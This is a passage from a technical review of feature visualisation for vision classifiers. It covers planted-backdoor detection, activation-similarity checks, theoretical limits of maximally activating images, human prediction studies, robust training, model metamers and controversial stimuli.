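Ten more systems had two cues each. Five gave a high score only if both cues were present, for example a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA identified both cues in 80% of these. In the other five, either cue was enough for a high score, and SAIA identified both in only 20%. Li and colleagues think it stops searching after finding one. Activation maximisation has a similar weakness, because if wood alone already gives the highest possible score, adding a beach can't raise it.

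Some planted cues have no connection with the class at all. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, consider a company that trains a classifier for a customer and secretly adds unrelated pictures under one of the labels, so that those pictures later trigger that class. A hidden rule like this is called a backdoor. An inspector who knows the proper training data and recipe can look for it as follows:

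1. Train a small pool of networks, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. Synthesise images from the suspect network, with a term in the search that pushes them away from the clean training data.
3. Measure how differently the suspect network and each clean network respond to these images, and take the median difference.
4. Use the pool to set the threshold above which a network counts as suspicious.

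Berta and colleagues report that this method often separates clean and backdoored networks completely, most reliably when the inspector asks for a robust classifier. An ordinary search may end with a good image of a cow and never reach the images that activate the backdoor, so in the second step the inspector deliberately searches elsewhere. Anyone studying output neurons faces the same problem.

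The method doesn't carry over to natural shortcuts. If all the training photographs of cows contain grass, the clean networks in the pool will learn to rely on grass too, and the suspect network will look normal beside them.

### Cues that the strongest images hide

All of these searches look for high-scoring images. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, give an example where those are the wrong images to examine. They trained a small convolutional network to classify white shapes on black as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the test images, position was unrelated to class.

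They then ranked the test images by the logit of the "square" neuron. The six highest were all large squares, and they were not concentrated on the left. Of six images drawn at random from those with a logit near zero, three were non-squares on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. Position clearly affected the score, but this could not be seen from the top images.

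To see how this can happen, suppose a neuron receives separate evidence from shape and from position, and its logit is the larger of the two.

| Image | Evidence from shape | Evidence from position | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large square on the left | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Large square on the right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Heart on the left | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Heart on the right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search for the highest logit would produce a large square in a position determined by the starting image. But if the heart neuron gives the heart on the left a logit of 3, the network will classify it as a square. If the square neuron had added the two pieces of evidence together, the square on the left would have scored 14, and the search would have exposed the bias. Whether the strongest images reveal a cue therefore depends on how the neuron combines it with other cues, which is usually unknown.

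Six images are a small sample, and at this level of bias the network's accuracy on the unbiased test set was no worse than without the bias. O'Mahony and colleagues found the same pattern at bias levels that did reduce accuracy. They also applied the idea to photographs by grouping similar CelebA images with a "blond" logit near zero. One cluster contained blond people with features associated with men, the group that ordinarily trained networks classify least accurately. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data from such clusters raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA and from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds. The zero point of a logit is arbitrary, so inspecting a range of scores is safer.

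O'Mahony and colleagues ranked existing images, but synthesis can hide a cue in the same way. For example, the strongest sampled images for the DINOv3 tennis-ball feature did not reveal its response to the court.

The tests with two cues give a rough idea of how little an unsuccessful search shows. Suppose there is an even chance that a neuron has a second sufficient cue. If a method finds such cues one time in five and never raises a false alarm, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability of a hidden cue from 50% to 44%. If it finds them four times in five, the probability falls to 17%. The one-in-five rate comes from only five artificial systems, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. Most of the methods in this section have no measured miss rate. Before counting the absence of a fence in a llama image as evidence against a shortcut, a researcher would have to plant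 similar shortcuts in similar networks and show that the method usually finds them.

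## Do synthesised images tell us how the neuron treats photographs?

A fence in an image synthesised for the llama neuron is informative only if fences also affect how that neuron responds to photographs. Researchers can test this one cue at a time. More generally, they can compare how the network processes synthesised images and photographs, or show people images synthesised for a neuron and ask them to predict its response to photographs.

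### Comparing activations layer by layer

A synthesised cow might get a high cow logit by activating much the same neurons as photographs of cows do, or by activating quite different ones. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) introduces a check that distinguishes these cases and applies it to the output neurons of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). The synthesised images came from a widely used form of activation maximisation that randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image during the search and uses no trained generator.

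The check works on one layer at a time:

1. Run two images through the network and list all the activations that each produces in the layer.
2. Rank the activations within each list and compute the rank correlation between the lists. It is 1 if the order is the same, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
3. Average this correlation over many pairs of photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), many pairs of photographs of different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and many pairs of a synthesised image and a photograph of its class ($r_{\text{syn}}$).
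4. Rescale the result:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{syn}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the synthesised images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means that the synthesised images resemble photographs of their class no more than photographs of something else do.

Suppose a layer has five neurons, and a photograph of a cat gives them the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, from weakest to strongest.

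| Other image | Ranks of the same five neurons | Correlation with the cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Another photograph of a cat | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.9 |
| Photograph of an aeroplane | 3, 4, 1, 2, 5 | 0.2 |
| Synthesised cat | 4, 2, 1, 3, 5 | 0.3 |

The score is $(0.3 - 0.2)/(0.9 - 0.2)$, or about 0.14. The correlation of 0.3 is only slightly higher than the correlation for an aeroplane, although it may look like moderate agreement.

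Geirhos and colleagues chose ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. They used a sample of the possible pairs because comparing all the validation photographs in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years. The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and then rose. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

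### What a low score means

Low scores in the earliest layers are expected, because these layers respond to edges and textures, and synthesised images have unnatural fine detail. Low scores in higher layers are more serious because neurons there respond to parts of objects. A viewer may see paws in a synthesised cat, but the network may not be treating those shapes as paws if the image's activations in the middle layers are no closer to those for a cat photograph than the activations for a picture of a pizza are.

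The rise in similarity near the output is weaker evidence than it seems. A search for a high logit pushes the features $h$ in the direction of the neuron's weights $w_c$, and photographs of the class also have features that lie roughly in that direction. A successful search therefore produces some similarity in the last layers, whatever the image looks like. Even a fooling image made of noise would probably show some.

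Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthesised images of this kind do not explain how networks process photographs. To test whether this is merely because the images differ from the training data, as many ordinary photographs do, they recomputed the two baselines with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but networks are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. In both collections, two photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activations than a synthesised image and an ImageNet photograph did, except in the last few layers.

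This control doesn't entirely settle the matter. Both photographs in each pair came from the same unfamiliar collection, so they differed from the training data in similar ways, whereas a synthesised image and a photograph differ from it in different ways. A closer comparison would pair ImageNet-V2 photographs with ImageNet photographs of the same class.

The measure is also sensitive to layout. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 features at each of 112 by 112 positions, and the check treats every position separately. An image with the right parts in unusual places would score low even if it activated the right features. Photographs of a class also differ in layout, but photographers tend to put the object near the middle. Averaging each feature over the whole image before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap is due to layout.

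A low score weakens the image as evidence about how the neuron responds to cats, but it isn't evidence that the neuron failed to learn the class concept. A class concept, as defined here, concerns which images a neuron responds to, and the cat neuron may respond well to real cats even if the search finds another way to activate it. An image with a low score can still be useful. Carloni's llama image with its fence mesh came from a similar search and might well fail the check, but it suggested a cue that researchers could test with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using synthesised images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

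### What a pass would leave open

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient, and give a case where it would miss the problem. Suppose all the training photographs of cows show grass, and the cow neuron has learned to respond only to grass. If a search produces a realistic image of a cow in a meadow, the image will activate much the same neurons as photographs of cows in meadows and pass the check, even though the cow itself contributes nothing to the logit.

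Geirhos and colleagues point out that real photographs of the class also pass this check. A method that returned a training photograph would therefore get an excellent score without searching for anything. The check measures whether the network processes an image as it processes photographs of the class, but not which parts of the image the output neuron uses.

They ask anyone who proposes a new synthesis method to run the check. It is still unknown whether later methods pass it. Görgün and colleagues evaluated VITAL by how often classifiers recognised its images and by two studies with human participants, and they note that research on feature visualisation still lacks agreed benchmarks. These evaluations measure how recognisable the images are, but an image can be recognisable without producing the same activations as a photograph.

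VITAL would probably score well if the check ignored positions, because its search already matches the activations of real photographs. For the same reason, a pass would be weaker evidence, since the search would have targeted what the check measures. Running the check on layers that the search had not tried to match would be more informative. Even then, the basic version of VITAL could pass without revealing anything about the output neuron, because it ignores that neuron's weights. Images from a trained generator may also score better than those Geirhos and colleagues tested, but the example of the cow in the meadow shows that a better score would not settle what the neuron uses.

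### The highest point of a function

Suppose a search found the image that excites the neuron most, and the network processed it just like a photograph. How much would that image reveal about the neuron's response to other images? Take two functions of a number $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x^9$$

Both functions rise all the way from their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ to their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. But at $x = 0.7$, $f$ is 0.70 and $g$ is only 0.04.

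If $x$ stands for how closely a picture resembles the neuron's best image, $f$ responds fairly strongly when $x$ is most of the way to its maximum, while $g$ hardly responds until $x$ is almost at its maximum. Activation maximisation would return the same image with the same activation for both neurons.

Geirhos and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They treat a neuron as a function from images to activations within a fixed range, and assume that the viewer knows exactly which image gives the highest activation, which gives the lowest, and what both activations are. The viewer may use any rule $D$ to predict the responses to all other images from this information. One simple rule is to always predict the midpoint between the two activations, which gives an error of at most half the range.

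The theorem states that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every neuron $f$ and every rule $D$, there is another function $f'$ with the same extremes, for which

$$\max_x \big| f'(x) - D(x) \big| \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof uses only two functions. One stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises steadily to 1, and the other rises to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there.

| $x$ | $x$ itself | $x^9$ | Late climb | Early climb |
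|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $x = 0.5$, the late climb gives 0 and the early climb gives 1. Both have the same extremes, so the viewer has to make the same prediction for both, and it will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

We also cannot guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether the response to a new image is closer to the highest or the lowest activation. At $x = 0.7$, "closer to the highest" is right for $f$ and wrong for $g$.

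Knowing more about the function helps little. Geirhos and colleagues show that the result still holds if the viewer knows that the function is a neural network, that it consists of straight pieces, or that it only rises. For convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards, they prove a weaker result, in which the largest error can still be a quarter of the range. Knowing a limit on how quickly the response can change helps only if that limit is tight. The extremes determine the whole function if it is constant or a straight line in a single variable.

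Even a weighted sum of two features can be impossible to recover. If both features must lie between 0 and 1, the two lawn-mower neurons from the earlier example have the same best image and the same worst image, an empty one, so knowing both extremes doesn't reveal which neuron relies mostly on grass. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the image could avoid this problem for weighted sums, but there is no such workaround for a deep network.

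### A missing guarantee

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that synthesised images are useless in practice. The paper constructs a counterexample for every rule, but doesn't claim that real neurons often behave like the counterexamples. If training usually produced neurons that respond in proportion to how well an image matches their best image, a viewer who assumed this would usually be right.

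How often training produces such functions is an open problem. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. They acknowledge that the training data may make such functions more or less likely, and that finding out would require a much better theory of how networks learn. A set of highly activating photographs has the same limit, since two functions can share their top five or ten images and still differ on others.

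If simpler functions are easier to understand from their highest point, people should predict a neuron's response better when it is closer to linear. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 hidden neurons of Inception-V1 with human prediction scores. They started searches from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from one step to the next. Neurons with smaller changes during the first steps had somewhat higher human scores (a rank correlation of −0.36). But how far the whole search deviated from a straight line had a correlation of only 0.02 with human scores. They call the evidence preliminary.

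The limit matters most when photographs activate the neuron far below its maximum, as they often do. Geirhos and colleagues report that synthesised images usually activate hidden neurons much more strongly than photographs do, though the gap is smaller in a robust ResNet-50. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found a similar gap in a different kind of model, which predicts human brain activity. They synthesised an image to excite a brain region that responds to faces. The image contained face-like features and reached a predicted activity of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face. The comparison uses only one photograph, but it shows that a recognisable synthetic face can produce a much stronger predicted response than a real one.

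People with access to a network can also alter its synthesised images with little effect on its accuracy, so these images are poor evidence about a network from an untrusted source.

### Predicting which photograph excites a neuron

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can use synthesised images to predict how channels in the hidden layers of Inception-V1 respond to photographs. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and were asked which one activated it more.

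| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 82% |
| Photographs | 92% |
| None | close to 50% |

Participants clearly learned something about the channel's response to photographs from the synthesised images, but they learned more from real photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The experiment had only ten participants. In a second experiment with the same arrangement and 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with synthesised images and 91% with photographs.

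Experts did no better than lay people. Choosing channels whose synthesised images looked especially clear didn't reliably raise the scores either, so careful selection cannot fully explain the earlier success of such images in publications. Participants varied widely in what they found intuitive, and several said the synthesised images were exhausting to interpret.

Reference photographs have an advantage in this task because the new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that predicting responses to photographs is what matters in practice. They add that defenders of the method expect synthesised images to reveal a neuron's preferences more precisely because they don't have to look natural. Not having to look natural gave the synthesised images no advantage in this experiment.

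*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the comparison to nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses about 767 hidden neurons and channels. Photographs helped more than synthesised images for every network. Photographs led to about 80% correct choices, with little difference between old and new networks. Synthesised images helped more with a robust ResNet-50 than with an ordinary one, but still less than photographs did.

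Synthesised images also tended to be less helpful for more accurate networks. This may be due more to the search than to the networks, since researchers had developed most of the search's settings on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the term that encourages variety for each network, but they did not redesign the rest of the method. They also note that there is no generally accepted way to synthesise such images for vision transformers.

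### Predicting a response without knowing its cause

These scores come from photographs at opposite ends of a neuron's range, which makes the task as easy as possible. When the 2023 experiment used less extreme photographs, performance dropped sharply. Extreme photographs also make it possible to choose correctly for the wrong reason.

Suppose a neuron responds only to grass. Of the photographs that activate it most strongly, 95% show a cow on grass and 5% show grass alone. The photographs that activate it least show neither. One participant believes the neuron responds to cows, and another believes it responds to grass.

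| Participant's belief | Correct on strongest versus weakest photographs | Correct on empty meadow versus cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to cows | 97.5% | 0% |
| It responds to grass | 100% | 100% |

The first participant has to guess when neither photograph shows a cow, and is right half the time. This participant would have a false belief about what excites the neuron but still score 97.5%, which would look like excellent understanding. The problem is worse when the reference images are photographs, because they contain the same combination of cow and grass.

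Researchers have claimed that synthesised images avoid this problem by separating the features that cause a neuron to activate from those that only accompany them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a hidden channel of Inception-V1 and made two copies of each. In one copy, a square patch covered the place where it reduced the activation most. In the other, the patch covered the place where the activation stayed highest. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the channel more.

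If someone knows that a channel responds to a dog's eyes and not to the whole face, they should be able to tell that covering the eyes matters more than covering an ear. There were 50 online participants in each of five groups:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, or photographs blurred outside the important patch | 66–67% |
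| None | 60% |

Synthesised images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Showing both kinds together didn't help further, although many researchers recommend it. The participants' lack of effort is unlikely to explain these results, because two of the researchers who ran the study did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

The group with no references scored well above 50% because the photographs themselves contain clues. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have given 63%, and so would always choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainer area. Someone who knew nothing about the channel could therefore have scored close to 67%.

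Synthesised images may still contain causal information despite these results. Each patch had the same size and shape, so it might cover several features, and for some channels neither the reference images nor the photographs made the relevant feature clear. People also did better when the effects of the two patches differed more. But if synthesised images revealed causes as directly as their defenders suggest, they should have had some advantage over photographs on this task.

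### Getting the right answer by elimination

Participants can also use the weakly activating reference images to rule out an answer without knowing what the neuron responds to. If all of these images show maize, for example, and one of the two new photographs does too, the other must be correct.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters. They repeated the task from the 2023 experiment with two of the same networks, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each neuron's ranking (25,000th of 50,000). These photographs carry little or no information about what activates the neuron, so people relying on them should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

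The difference between these two baselines can change conclusions about networks. In 2023, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look easier to interpret. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, but this is only a rough correction, because people who understand the strongly activating images may not need to use elimination.

The control used only photographs, so it doesn't show how much elimination contributed to the scores for synthesised images. Elimination can't account for all of the benefit, though. In one of Borowski and colleagues' conditions, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they couldn't use elimination. They still chose correctly about 65% of the time when the image was synthesised, compared with 73% when it was a photograph.

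Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers tested features extracted from six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Each feature's explanation consisted of a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the feature responded in those photographs.

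Because participants saw all three together, we can't tell from the scores what the MACO image added. The scores do show that confidence is a poor guide to understanding, so a viewer who feels sure of what a synthesised image shows may be no closer to knowing what the network responds to. When describing features, participants were more confident about DINOv2 than about any other network, yet DINOv2 came last both in how well people located its features and in how closely their descriptions agreed.

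### Hidden neurons and output neurons

Nearly all of these prediction experiments concern hidden neurons, channels or features, so the percentages don't carry over to output neurons. The main difference is that an output neuron has a class name. A participant who knows that the neuron stands for "cow" can choose a photograph of a cow over one of a teapot without seeing a synthesised image, so the name provides a shortcut, much as elimination does in the earlier task.

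The need for a baseline does carry over. To test a claim that a synthesised image explains the cow neuron, we should compare people who have seen the image with people who have seen only the neuron's name or its top-ranked photographs. The warning about extreme photographs also carries over. Most of the highest-scoring photographs for "cow" will show cows, and most of the lowest-scoring ones will not, whether the neuron uses the animal or the grass.

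Fel and colleagues' experiment with covered photographs is the closest existing test, because it used output neurons. MACO's images helped participants more than the older method's did, so better synthesis methods may reveal more about how neurons treat photographs than the early results suggest. A single experiment with selected neurons can't establish this, however. The experiment also measured only which parts of a photograph matter, and covering the cow's head doesn't show whether the neuron would respond to an empty meadow.

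A stricter experiment would use pairs of photographs for which the class name doesn't help participants predict which has the higher logit. Both might show cows, one on a beach and the other in a meadow, with clearly different cow logits. One group would know only the name "cow", and another would also see the synthesised image. If the image shows grass and the second group is more often right that the cow on the beach has the lower logit, the difference between the groups measures what the image added. The researcher would also need pairs in which the cow on the beach has the higher logit, because otherwise participants could do well by assuming that grass raises the logit of every cow neuron.

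## Do people assign synthesised images to the same class as the network?

People could seldom tell what a fooling image was supposed to show, but most of those images came from ordinary classifiers. Images synthesised from robust classifiers look much more like their class, even without a trained generator. Several researchers have taken this as a sign that robust classifiers use features closer to those people use. To test this, researchers have shown synthesised images to people and compared their answers with the network's.

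### Why robust classifiers give recognisable images

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training photographs. Robust training, also called adversarial training, lowers the loss on the worst version of each photograph within a small distance $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

At each step, the program searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on a photograph $x$, then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed photograph.

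Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use a simple model to explain how this changes the features a classifier relies on. Each image belongs to class $+1$ or $-1$ and has one strong feature that equals the class 95% of the time. It also has $d$ weak features, each of which varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of $\eta$ times the class. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the class 51% of the time, but the average of all the weak features does 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses that average and barely changes the strong feature.

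| What the classifier uses | Accuracy | Accuracy after shifts of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features, while robust training favours the strong one and reduces accuracy somewhat. So a search can raise an ordinary classifier's logit by adding up thousands of invisible changes, but it has to change something larger to raise a robust classifier's logit. People are more likely to notice that larger change.

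In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 to synthesise images of a chosen class. They drew a blurry image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs of that class, then changed it to lower the network's loss for the class while staying within a fixed distance of the starting image. They used no smoothness penalty or generator. Randomly selected results show recognisable animals and objects.

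The starting image is still a weak image prior, because it supplies typical colours and a rough layout. On the Inception Score, which rewards images that another network classifies confidently and into many different classes, the ImageNet images scored 259, ahead of 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. But they did much worse on a measure of distance from real photographs, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other networks, so the other network's confident classifications are weak evidence of realism.

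Recognisable images also don't guarantee accurate classification. The robust classifier used to generate the ImageNet samples was only 45% accurate. Robust training doesn't rule out shortcuts either. A different robust classifier, trained to tell horses from zebras, seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and the attempt to turn images of zebras into images of horses failed.

### The case for more human-like features

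In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust training is a way to choose a network's invariances. People ignore very small changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore them shares at least that invariance with people, which should push it towards features similar to the ones people use.

One experiment tested the features in the layer just below the output neurons. It started from one photograph, say of a dog, and changed it until its features nearly matched those of another, say of a fish. With an ordinary network, the result often still looked like the dog, a failure similar to the excessive invariance described earlier, whereas with a robust network it looked like the fish. This also worked for target photographs from classes the robust network had never been trained on. Activation maximisation on single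 features of the robust network gave recognisable patterns without any image prior, and the same patterns appeared in the photographs that activated those features most.

These results show that the robust network's features retain more of what people see in a picture, but not that the output neurons weigh those features as people would. It is also unclear why robust training has this effect. *MAGIC* (2022) describes two competing explanations, one that robust networks learn higher-level features and another that robust training keeps the gradient closer to the directions in which natural images vary. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) cites a case where training against a weak adversary gave readable gradients but little or no robustness. If the second explanation is right, readable images may reflect the path of the search more than what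 the neuron has learned.

### Small changes that also shift people's judgements

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether changes to an image designed to mislead a network also mislead people. They took photographs from nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and crab, and used several versions of ResNet-50 to find changes that altered the network's answer. People saw each changed photograph for a fifth of a second and picked one of the nine categories.

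The largest changes in the main comparison had a length of 30, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure. When an ordinary network guided the changes, people's answers hardly changed. When a robust network guided them, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. Changes aimed at a particular category made people choose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, with the same limit on the total change, had no such effect.

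These changes are small only compared with the distance between photographs. A change of length 30, spread over 150,528 values, typically shifts each value by 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about twelve times the average change in the ostrich experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, and large enough to draw faint new features on the picture. But random changes of the same length don't stop people from recognising the object, so the direction of the change matters.

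This is good evidence that the robust network's class scores depend partly on features that people also use. The match was incomplete, because people needed changes about twice as large as a second copy of the network did before their answers shifted as often. The experiment also tests only whether changes that strongly affect the network affect people too, so it leaves out changes that have little effect on the network.

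### Images that the network treats like a photograph

Model metamers test what the network ignores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

1. Run a photograph $x$ through the network and record the activations $h_l(x)$ in one layer $l$.
2. Start a new image $x'$ from random noise.
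3. Change $x'$ step by step to reduce the relative difference between the two sets of activations:

$$\frac{\lVert h_l(x') - h_l(x) \rVert}{\lVert h_l(x) \rVert}$$

4. Keep the result only if its activations match far better than those of two random photographs do, and the network gives it the same class as the original.

Each later layer depends only on the one before it, so if the activations match closely in layer $l$, they also match closely in every layer after it. The metamer of a cow photograph therefore produces nearly the same logit as the photograph at every output neuron, including the cow neuron. Fooling images can excite a neuron more than any photograph does, but metamers keep it in its normal range, so extreme activation can't explain why people fail to recognise metamers.

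Feather and colleagues showed metamers to groups of about 20 people, who sorted them into 16 categories. Metamers of early layers looked almost like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell layer by layer, and for the last layers of ordinary networks it was close to the 6% expected from guessing. Many of those metamers looked like noise. The result was similar for ten ordinary networks, including some trained on much larger datasets, and for networks trained without class labels. Training on the repainted photographs that raise shape bias didn't improve recognition.

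Robust training made metamers of the late layers considerably easier for people to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size did not, and adding a smoothness penalty to the search helped less. But people still recognised late-layer metamers of every robust network less well than photographs. Across 25 robust networks, the correlation between a network's robustness and how well people recognised its metamers was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance.

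### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The other networks failed to recognise most metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, and the metamers they failed to recognise were largely the ones that people failed to recognise too. So each network treats some images as equivalent because of invariances that are specific to that network and have little to do with the classes. Metamers from robust networks transferred better, which suggests that robust training removes some of these invariances.

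If that is right, matching several networks at once should give more recognisable images, because an image would have to satisfy all of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching to a different network every ten steps of the search. Groups of convolutional networks gave recognisable metamers even for late layers, whereas single networks did not. Ordinary transformers did not benefit, and robust transformers gave natural-looking images with low recognition scores. These scores came from other classifiers, not from people.

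People may have peculiar invariances of their own. Nobody can make metamers for an individual person, because that would require access to the activations in that person's visual system. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduce these invariances in networks, so a recognition system need not have them.

Passing the metamer test would show little by itself, because a network that copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers but could not classify anything. Failing the test is more informative, but mainly about noise-like images that no camera would produce. Like a fooling image, a failure does not show how the neuron responds to photographs.

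### Making two classifiers disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compare classifiers by synthesising images on which they disagree. Suppose network A should see a 7 and network B a 3. The search maximises

$$\min\{\, p_A(7),\; 1 - p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1 - p_B(7) \,\}$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that the image contains a 7 according to A. If A gives 0.95 for 7 and 0.10 for 3, while B gives 0.90 for 3 and 0.15 for 7, the score is 0.85. Taking the minimum means that one confident network can't make up for an undecided one. Each class has a separate probability here, so a network can also report several digits in an image, or none.

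An adversarial example is an error only if the change to the image has left its true class intact, which is hard to guarantee for large changes. A controversial stimulus, an image that two networks A and B assign to different classes, avoids this problem because A and B can't both be right. Researchers can synthesise the image first and then ask people to classify it. People may agree with A, with B or with neither.

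Golan and colleagues compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits and seven classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, with 90 participants in total. When both classifiers in a pair had ordinary training, people usually saw no digit or object in the images, which counts against both classifiers. When one of two digit classifiers was robust to changes that were small by the length measure used above, the images showed traces of digits, and people tended to agree with the robust classifier. Classifiers that also model the images themselves predicted people's answers best overall. No classifier predicted a participant's answers as well as the other participants' answers did.

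The network that best predicted people's answers depended on the kind of image. For ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, it was a VGG-16 without robust training. A network that agrees with people on photographs therefore may not agree with them on synthesised images.

### Four robust classifiers and 60 people

Setting two robust classifiers against each other in this way still often produces images that people can't recognise. This is a difference from people, but classifiers learn only to tell objects from each other, not from meaningless patterns. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore added a generator as an image prior in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, so that every image would contain something like an object.

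The study used four robust ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-L). The classifiers correctly labelled 71.0% to 79.7% of unaltered photographs, and 42.2% to 62.3% under a strong attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

The generator was BigGAN, which makes an image from a code of 128 numbers and a choice of class. The search also controlled how BigGAN mixed the two target classes, which made 130 numbers in all. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES sampled 22 sets of these numbers at a time, scored the resulting images, and moved its sampling towards the better ones, for up to 500 rounds. If one classifier should see class $A$ and the other class $B$, the score to minimise was

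$$-\log p_1(A) - \log p_2(B)$$

The eight classes were four animals (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). For each of the six pairs of classifiers and each of the 56 ordered pairs of classes, the team ran the search at least eight times and kept the three most controversial images, for a total of $6 \times 56 \times 3 = 1{,}008$ images.

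Sixty participants each judged 168 images, and ten people saw each image. They chose between the two target classes and stated whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The classifier's choice was whichever of the two classes had the higher logit. People also disagree with one another, and *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) proposes that images near a network's class boundaries increase this disagreement. Reznik and colleagues therefore measured how well other participants' choices predicted each person's choices.

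| Predictor of a participant's choice | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The four classifiers | Made to split that classifier from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other participants | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| The four classifiers | Made to split two of the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | All | 67.3% on average (60.7–73.2%) |
| Another single participant | All | 81.3% on average |

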